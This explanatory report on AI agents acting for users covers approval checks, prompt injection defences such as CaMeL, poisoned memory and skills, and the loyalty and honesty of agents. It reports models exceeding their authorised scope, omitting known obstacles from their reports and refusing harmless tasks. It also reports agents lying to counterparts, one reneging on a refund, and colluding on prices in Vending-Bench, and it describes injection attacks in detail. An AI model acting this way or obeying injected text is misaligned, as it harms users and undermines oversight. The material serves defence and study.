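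A deployer can let an assistant ask the user for approval less often when its actions can be undone. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can compare them. An assistant could likewise edit the text of an advertisement freely and ask only before accepting an offer. Drafts suit messages because a sent message can't be taken back, and a draft shows the user the exact words the recipient will get. But a user who sends twenty drafts a day will probably begin to skim them.

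Automatic checks are replacing many approval requests. Anthropic made its check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action it should block. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

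The check performs worse on real overreach than its result against the testers suggests. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the coding agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history. Because the check relies on the user's messages as evidence of consent, it would also give little protection if the software accepted an impostor as the user.

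Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

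### Training models to stay within scope

A provider can also train the model to recognise the limits of its authority. This would help most where nobody wrote a rule, as with Luo's dating profile. But providers also train agents to persist when a task is hard, and an agent that always looks for another way may look for one the user has not allowed.

After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

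Simulations by the UK AI Security Institute were less reassuring. In them, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software, Mint reports. Both findings can be correct, because a model may learn to respect limits in situations that resemble its training and still exceed them elsewhere. A score of 0% on one test therefore does not show that a model will stay within a user's mandate.

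On 28 September OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking for permission. Failing to ask and giving reports that the user cannot trust are the same two weaknesses that undermine approval.

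OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A user who gives it a long task should therefore check the outcome directly, especially when the model reports no problems.

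## Prompt injection and untrusted add-ons

An agent can stay within its mandate only if its model can tell which text comes from the user. Suppose a buyer's email about the bicycle includes a line asking the seller's assistant to forward the seller's other emails. The seller wanted the assistant to read the email, but nobody gave the buyer authority over the assistant. If the assistant forwards the emails, the buyer has carried out a *prompt injection*, an attack in which a model wrongly treats text from an outside source as an instruction.

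### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness joins the system prompt, the user's request and the buyer's email into a single sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, and providers train models to give an email less authority than the user. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and only training determines how much weight the model gives them.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

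Attackers can also imitate the labels. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. A web page misused the control markers in OpenClaw's prompts, and the model ran a program nobody had approved. The program then added instructions to future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending the agent commands.

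Prompt injection differs from *jailbreaking*, in which users try to make a model break its provider's rules, for example to get a recipe for a weapon. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because they don't mind if a model embarrasses its provider. The terms vary, though, and *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) calls a user's own attempts "direct" prompt injection and attacks through outside text "indirect".

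Ordinary fraud relies on false facts instead of instructions. A buyer who sends a fake payment confirmation tricks the agent into believing it has been paid, but the agent is still following its user's instruction to hand over the bicycle after payment. The same lie could work on a person, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent it. An agent that obeys a stranger in open conversation, as Ash did, has instead misjudged who has authority over it.

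### Private data, outside content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three things that lets an attacker steal a user's data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker can write
- a way to send information out.

A selling assistant with access to the user's email has all three, because it can read old messages, receive new ones from strangers and send replies. Willison also describes a GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol that combined them in one tool. It could read public comments, open private projects and publish proposed changes. In other cases each tool is harmless alone, and the user creates the danger by connecting several of them.

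Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but at a cost.

| What the deployer removes | In the bicycle sale | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent gets the advertisement and a list of free viewing times, but no access to the inbox | It can't look up the receipt or repair history for a buyer |
| Outside content | The agent reads only the user's messages | It can't read offers, so the user has to deal with buyers |
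| A way out | The agent writes drafts and has no internet access | The sale waits whenever the user is away |

Removing the private data interferes least with a bicycle sale. Blocking every route for sending data out is harder than it looks, because an agent can leak information by loading an image from an attacker's website or by giving the user a link to click.

An attacker could still make an agent with no private data accept a very low offer or delete the advertisement, so the agent also needs limits on its actions.

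Prompt injection attacks have happened outside laboratories. According to AgentWiki, an attacker put an injection in the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding tool. When a bot that sorted the reports processed the title, the attacker was able to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Someone then released a malicious version of the software.

### How often attacks succeed

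Providers train models to ignore instructions in outside text, and newer models resist attacks much better. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Anthropic's models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from TechFeed.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
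|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | A benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | A newer benchmark with 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

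The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another, as Opus 4.6 was.

Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can keep sending messages. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For Opus 4.5, that would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was only 63%, which suggests that nearly every attack fails in some scenarios, while others take few attempts.

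The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were an independent random sample, this result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers can also invent methods the test did not include.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's own safety reports, although outside organisations helped develop some of the tests. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI had published them for one, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's models may appear more often in such tables partly because the company discloses more.

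TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks arrived directly in the chat, but a higher one when they came through tools and outside content. An assistant that reads email is exposed to attacks through outside content.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of five models without special defences, each run on 949 attack cases. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The attacks came from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score does not show it would resist stronger attacks designed for it.

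### Is trained resistance enough?

Critics of relying on training argue that a model receives a single stream of text and has to judge which parts are instructions, and a learned judgement will sometimes be wrong. Attackers can exploit even rare mistakes, because they can phrase an instruction in endless ways and try again after each failure. Willison therefore considers a filter that catches 95% or even 99% of attacks a failure by the standards of software security. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

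One could reply that people already rely on imperfect protection. Spam filters miss some fraudulent emails, and even experienced people sometimes fall for them. If an attack rarely works and the victim loses little, most attackers will give up or look elsewhere. A model that resists 98% of determined attempts may also be more careful than a tired user.

This reply is reasonable for a single assistant selling a bicycle, but weaker for a popular product. One person falling for a trick doesn't make everyone else fall for it, but thousands of assistants may run the same model, so a message that fools one may fool many. A message sent to 100,000 assistants that worked 0.2% of the time would affect about 200 users, and one that worked reliably could affect far more.

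A low attack success rate is good enough when the possible loss is small and the user can undo it, but not for an inbox that receives password-reset emails, because one successful attack could give the attacker access to the user's other accounts.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less useful. In Peters-Gill's test, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no attack in them. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so it may refuse less often in ordinary use.

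### Filters, isolation and narrow permissions

A deployer can add a filter that removes suspicious instructions before the text reaches the main model, or mark outside text so that the model treats it with more caution. Both methods take little work but still depend on a model's judgement. For Opus 4.6, extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A strict filter may also remove instructions the agent needs, such as "Please reply by Friday" in a buyer's message.

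Simple pattern filters and human approval are weak protection on their own. In 2025, IBM researchers tested two proprietary agent systems from an attacker's point of view. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get around pattern filters and could hide instructions from the person approving a task while the agent still read them.

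Running an agent in an isolated environment limits what a successful attack can reach. The agent can't delete the user's personal files, though it can't help organise them either. Isolation does not protect the accounts the user has connected, so an isolated agent with full access to an inbox can still leak emails. Narrow permissions, such as access to only one folder of that inbox, reduce this risk, but the user then has to decide in advance what access each task needs.

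### CaMeL: planning before reading

A stronger approach keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into a *privileged model*, which receives the user's request and plans the work, and a *quarantined model*, which reads outside text but has no tools. The quarantined model could still return false information, such as an attacker's email address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each piece of information came from.

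Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an email task. Here is a similar one for the bicycle. The user asks the assistant to find the buyer's address in the latest email and remind them about Saturday's viewing. The privileged model writes a short program:

```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
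    "Find the buyer's email address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Saturday",
           body="The viewing is at 10:00.")
```

The assistant then works through the task as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. It never reads the email.
2. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the first line. It stores the email and attaches tags that record its source and who may read it.
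3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, nothing happens, because this model has no tools and the program has no such step.
4. The interpreter tags the address as information that came from the email. An attacker may have influenced it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the user's rules. If the address belongs to a trusted contact, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it asks the user.

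The protection does not depend on either model recognising the attack. The design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has an easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that supplies the privileged model would then not receive the email.

CaMeL does not prevent every harmful result. The quarantined model could return the wrong time for a viewing, and a message could still go to the wrong trusted contact. Its developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the rules, and that users who are asked too often can end up approving everything. A selling assistant would ask often, because each new buyer is an unknown contact.

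The fixed plan also makes the agent less flexible. A program can branch, for example by asking the user about offers of at least $60 and countering lower ones with $70. But if the buyer offers a guitar for the bicycle, the program may have no suitable branch, and the privileged model can't read the message to write one. A request such as "do what my landlord's email asks" doesn't fit the design at all, because the user wants the outside text to determine the actions.

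Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out another weakness. CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches each action, so a plan may run for a long time before a rule stops it. Their addition checks all possible paths through the program before it starts. For example, a deployer could require:

Always(accept_offer ⇒ user_approved)

This means that on every path, the agent accepts an offer only with the user's approval. If a plan breaks the rule, the software shows the privileged model a path that fails and prompts it to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

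### What the protection costs, and where it fails

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo in early results, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss in performance in 2026, when they tested multi-agent systems on 112 workplace tasks. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may continue to shrink as models improve. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before it has seen one, so the researchers had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output.

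They also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. In one test, they planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the applicants' details to an outside address. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about the applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The first two agents followed their original plans, but the coordinator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the details to the outside address.

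Peters-Gill and colleagues call it *boundary laundering* when outside text becomes a trusted instruction by passing from one agent to another. They proved that, under mild assumptions, if a system has more than one agent and any tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text change the system's plan.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. For example, the instruction might be "send this text to the colleague", while the summary is held in a variable that the planning model can't read. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The extra loss in completed workplace tasks averaged 3.2 points.

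The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so these results show only whether an attacker can change the plan, not how well the system prevents false data from misdirecting a legitimate step.

### Malicious skills and exposed installations

If a user installs a skill that contains an attacker's code, the attacker may not need to send the agent a message. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* that attackers uploaded malicious skills to OpenClaw's public marketplace, which did not check them rigorously before publishing them.

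An add-on's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. MITRE describes a January 2026 demonstration in which researchers published a poisoned skill and exploited a weakness in the marketplace to make it look trustworthy. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

Other risks come from the software around the model. In the same month, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. He could use them to read the credentials for connected services and give the agent commands. Another flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker take over an installation after the user clicked a single link. The attacker could then turn off user approval and run commands outside the sandbox. An approval step therefore protects the user only if an attacker can't change its settings.

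LangChain has had serious flaws too, including CVE-2025-68664, disclosed in December 2025. It concerned *serialisation*, the conversion of a program's data into a form it can store and load again. LangChain uses a special marker to identify its own objects in stored data. The flaw allowed outside data to contain the same marker, so a program loading that data could mistake it for a trusted object and expose secrets such as access keys. The flaw resembles prompt injection, but it was in ordinary code, so developers could fix it with an update.

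### Poisoned memory on a live assistant

A successful injection can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it. In February 2026, MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same memory, without recording how much to trust each one. OpenClaw has since begun to track the source of some changes.

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what poisoned files can do on a working OpenClaw installation with access to Gmail, Stripe and local files. They used their own accounts and Stripe's test mode, so no real money moved. The 12 scenarios included sending a passport scan to a stranger, issuing refunds and deleting emails.

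In most tests, the researchers changed the agent's stored files and then made an ordinary request in a new session. For example, they added a false memory that the user regularly issued certain refunds, then asked for "the usual refund pass". An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

| What the researchers poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
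|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memories | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity or user files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its results for skills show the limits of training. Attacks written as text in a skill succeeded in 3.3% of cases, while those written as scripts always succeeded because the model ran the scripts without reading them.

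The best defence tested on Sonnet 4.5 was a security skill that gave the agent a checklist to follow before acting. It reduced the attack success rate to 17.5% for false memories and 9.2% for changed identity or user files, but malicious skills still succeeded in 63.8% of cases. Installing the checklist had little effect unless the agent loaded it at the start of each session.

The researchers also instructed the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their own memory and identity files. The share of malicious changes that the agents accepted fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average. But the agents also stopped making most legitimate changes, accepting at most 13.2% of them with any model. An assistant with this rule would rarely remember a new preference without asking.

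The study shows how much damage can follow once an attacker has gained access to an agent. The researchers gave the agents the false memories in direct messages and installed the malicious skills themselves. A real attacker would first have to find a way in, so these percentages do not measure how likely an ordinary user is to suffer an attack.

### What OpenClaw users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a specific security concern. It also studied 180 security issues that people reported to the project on GitHub.

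From these 342 reports, the researchers identified 521 weaknesses:

| Type of weakness | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | An agent has broader permissions than the user intended |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Private chats or keys become visible to others |
| Injection | 16.7% | Outside text influences the agent's actions |
| Execution | 11.7% | A skill runs harmful code |
| Secrets | 6.7% | Passwords are in plain text files |
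| Network | 4.2% | A control page is open to the internet |
| Resources | 3.5% | An agent repeats a failing task and uses up the user's budget |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | The user has no record of what the agent did |

The injection category also includes ordinary programming errors in how OpenClaw checks its input, so prompt injection accounts for less than a sixth of the weaknesses. Its share of the harm could be larger, because people can only report what they notice and a successful injection may leave no obvious sign. The researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness, and some reports describe worries or bad settings rather than losses.

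Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 suggestions from Reddit comments. The most common advice was to limit the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it (17%) and monitoring its actions (14%). Only 10% of the suggestions involved human approval. One user recommended giving an agent its own GitHub credentials so that it could only propose changes to a program.

A bicycle seller could follow the same advice by opening a separate email account for the sale. The seller would have another inbox to check, and the agent could not search old emails for the receipt. But if a buyer used a message to take control of the agent, the account would contain only messages about the bicycle.

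## Loyalty, honesty and legal responsibility

A separate email account can protect the seller's private messages from a buyer, but it does not protect the seller from the company that deploys the assistant. Suppose two buyers each offer $60 for the bicycle. One would pay in cash, and the other through a service that charges the seller $3 and shares the fee with that company. The seller's instructions allow either sale, so the assistant could choose the second buyer and cost the seller $3 without disobeying them.

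*Loyalty* means acting for the user's interests where the mandate leaves a choice open. Obedience means following instructions, and competence is the ability to get good results. An agent that overlooks the $3 fee is incompetent. An agent that picks the payment service because the deployer's system prompt favours it is obeying the deployer but is disloyal to the user. A loyal agent can still do a poor job, for example by turning down both buyers in the hope of a better offer that never comes.

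### The case for a duty of loyalty

The law requires people who act for others to be loyal to them, which lawyers call a *fiduciary* duty. For example, an estate agent who sells a client's house may not secretly take a commission from the buyer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this idea to AI agents and points out that software with no interests of its own can still fail its user, for instance by using the user's confidential information for marketing.

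In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the companies behind assistants should owe their users a fiduciary duty. These companies control how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users cannot inspect the training or the internal tests, so they can't check whether the assistant is working for them. They also rely on it more the longer they use it.

Control and dependence alone do not create this duty of loyalty, since an employer has power over an employee without owing them such a duty. Lange's argument therefore also depends on the claim that a company undertakes to act for the user when it designs an assistant that presents itself as being on the user's side and invites their trust, regardless of the terms of service.

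Under this view, a company can breach its duty without harming anyone. If a trustee invests a client's money in a business the trustee profits from, the trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client could not rely on the trustee's judgement. Similarly, a deployer that steers sellers to its partner's payment service to earn a commission would be disloyal even to a seller who lost nothing.

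Lange would require the company to remove such a conflict if it can. Otherwise, the company must keep it from affecting the assistant, for example by separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who design the assistant's behaviour and by letting outsiders review the training. If that fails, the company must stop the activity. Lange also derives duties to look for harms that users can't see, to revise the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship, and to warn users of important changes.

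### Objections to the duty

Lange places the agent's duty on companies, in proportion to what each controls. A provider would answer for the aims it trained into the model, and a deployer for a system prompt that favours its partners. This addresses the objection that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it can't agree to a duty or pay damages. Lange leaves open what happens when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

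A harder objection is that nobody can specify a user's interests precisely. The bicycle's owner may want a high price, a quick sale and a pleasant buyer, and may not know how to weigh them against each other. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if companies can't make their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release the agents. That goes too far, since human advisers also misjudge what their clients want. A better reply is that loyalty mainly limits the reasons an agent may act on. An inspector can check whether a commission affected how the agent ranked the buyers without knowing which buyer was best.

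Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. A seller's agent that served only the seller would hide worn brakes from the buyer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes an exception to loyalty for illegal actions, as the law does for human agents. This protects the buyer from fraud, but a lawful action can still harm a bystander, such as the housemate whose working hours are in the calendar. Loyalty therefore needs separate limits to protect others.

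The duty could also make assistants more expensive. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to show that advertising can make it profitable to serve people who would get no useful service from a subscription-only company. A cap on advertising would reduce commercial influence but could also remove that service. This is a good reason to allow advertising, but not to let advertisers secretly decide what an agent buys. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* would accept either an agent that works for the user or one whose user understands that it works for a company. The second option works only if people can use that information to protect themselves.

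### Sponsored recommendations

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when a deployer's interests conflict with the user's. The system prompt for a travel assistant encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not order it to. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at roughly half the price.

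Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Many models changed their behaviour when prompted to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 still often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time.

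In another test, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and in about 65% of those cases they did not make the sponsorship clear. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The rate for the OpenAI models fell from 53.0% to zero. Asking for a table is an easy remedy for someone choosing between two flights, but it doesn't help a user whose agent buys the ticket without showing them the options, or one who has no reason to suspect a sponsor.

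A table also doesn't help when the product itself is harmful. When a user described money troubles and the system prompt promoted payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials.

These experiments measured what models recommend but not what people do with the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people use either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The software randomly assigned one book in five to be sponsored. The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were, averaged across people. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

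| How the software promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion that the chatbot was told to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels made people more likely to identify the promoted books, but the fall in purchases was not statistically significant. Disclosure alone is therefore weak protection against a persuasive assistant.

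The experiment does not show that people ended up with worse books. The sponsored books were selected at random, and people who had faced persuasion were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group. A real sponsor would have more reason to promote a product that people would not choose on its merits.

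### Models that favour their own provider

The models in the sponsorship tests were following a deployer's hint, but a model can also favour its provider without being asked to. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst and mentioned that they might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely mentioned that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

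The researchers also had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, while OpenAI's Codex did the opposite in one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. Many of the effects were small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results can't be used to rank the companies.

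Agents can favour their provider in choices that commit the user long-term. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, asked models to write programs that needed an outside service offered by several companies, such as data storage. They compared each model with three models whose makers had no connection to the services. Six of ten models chose their own provider's services significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The gap reached 39.2 points when agents built whole projects. In the strongest case, once an agent had used its provider's service in the first file, the same provider accounted for 90.3% of the choices in later, unrelated files.

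*The Quiet Bundling* reports a similar pattern for tools that connect programs to AI models. Claude picked Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always picked OpenAI's. When told that the rival's tools were better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not.

None of this proves that a company planned the bias, since its training data may simply contain more of its own manuals. The user pays for the unnecessary service either way, but an accidental bias would first be a failure of care in Lange's terms. It could become disloyalty if the company knew about the bias and left it in place for profit.

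The bias does not seem to extend to a model's style of writing. Earlier research found that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed those results and found no detectable extra preference for text by the same model. Its author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public. A buyer's agent might therefore prefer a bicycle advertisement written by any company's model to one written by a person.

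A provider can also limit what an agent does for its user. Shapira and colleagues asked Quinn, one of their agents, about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research on censorship in language models. Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 through the service of its Chinese provider, Moonshot AI. It found the information and began to answer, but the service repeatedly cut it off with the message "An unknown error occurred". The researchers could not see inside the service, but both requests were on political topics, and they attribute the errors to the provider's restrictions on such topics. If the service had openly refused, the user would at least have known to look elsewhere.

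Some providers have published rules against divided loyalty. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, Claude should weigh the harm its own conduct could cause Anthropic but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight in advice. Deployers may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. The results for Claude show that a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

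### Withholding, bluffing and lying

A loyal agent still has to decide how honest to be with the other side, for example when a buyer asks for the lowest price and the seller it represents would accept $50.

| The agent's reply | What it is doing |
|---|---|
| "I'd rather not say, but I could do $65 today." | Withholding the limit |
| "I can't go below $65." | Bluffing about the limit |
| "Someone else has offered me $70." (Nobody has.) | Stating a falsehood about the world |
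| "The brakes are new." (They are worn.) | Stating a falsehood about the bicycle |

Withholding information is an ordinary part of bargaining, and the buyer can do it too. A bluff is untrue, but experienced negotiators expect it and discount it. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers reflect this. They forbid false statements of material fact, but they do not ordinarily treat what a client would accept as a material fact.

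An invented rival offer is more serious because the buyer may reasonably rely on it. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for allegedly making up a higher offer from someone else. A lie about the brakes is worse still because it could cause an injury. In US contract law, a buyer who relied on a false statement about something important can usually cancel the sale.

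Anthropic's constitution is stricter than the law. Under it, Claude should almost never deceive anyone it deals with, whether through outright lies, white lies or true statements arranged to mislead. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest with the other party without representing that party's interests. It may therefore keep the $50 limit secret, but should not claim that $65 is the lowest possible price. This puts the user at little disadvantage, because an agent can hold out for $65 without saying anything about its limit.

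An agent that withholds its user's maximum price may still reveal it. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can work out what a buyer would pay from how the agent describes the buyer. For example, an agent that mentions its user's profession to explain why they need a bicycle may reveal a good deal about their budget.

### What agents have told counterparts

In Project Deal, the agent that bargained as a cowboy said it had up to $100 for a bicycle, then pleaded poverty when it asked for a lower price. It gave away its budget by mentioning the $100, though everyone in the market had received the same amount. The plea of poverty was part of a character its user had requested, and the exaggerated style made it unlikely to mislead anyone.

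Another agent in the same market invented facts without such an excuse. While arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy "moving into my new place", and mentioned a chair there. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online and had lost track of its role as an agent. The day with the dog was free and went ahead, so the story seems to have done no harm. In the sale of a bicycle, a similar invention about why the owner was selling or how often they had used it could give the buyer grounds to cancel.

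Agents have also lied to gain an advantage. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and writing to suppliers and customers. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than any model previously tested. The model also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. In a version with several competing businesses, it arranged with rivals to keep prices up.

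The prompt had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the model showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation. A real deployer would probably write a more careful prompt. But the refund was for a snack, so the model broke its provider's honesty rule for a trivial gain. A seller who tells an agent to "get the best price, whatever it takes" may get similar dishonesty without asking for it.

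### Who is bound by the agent's deal

The law on making contracts through software is older than language models, but many questions about loyalty and liability have no legal framework yet. Anthropic was therefore only partly right when it wrote after Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that make transactions for people "simply don't exist yet".

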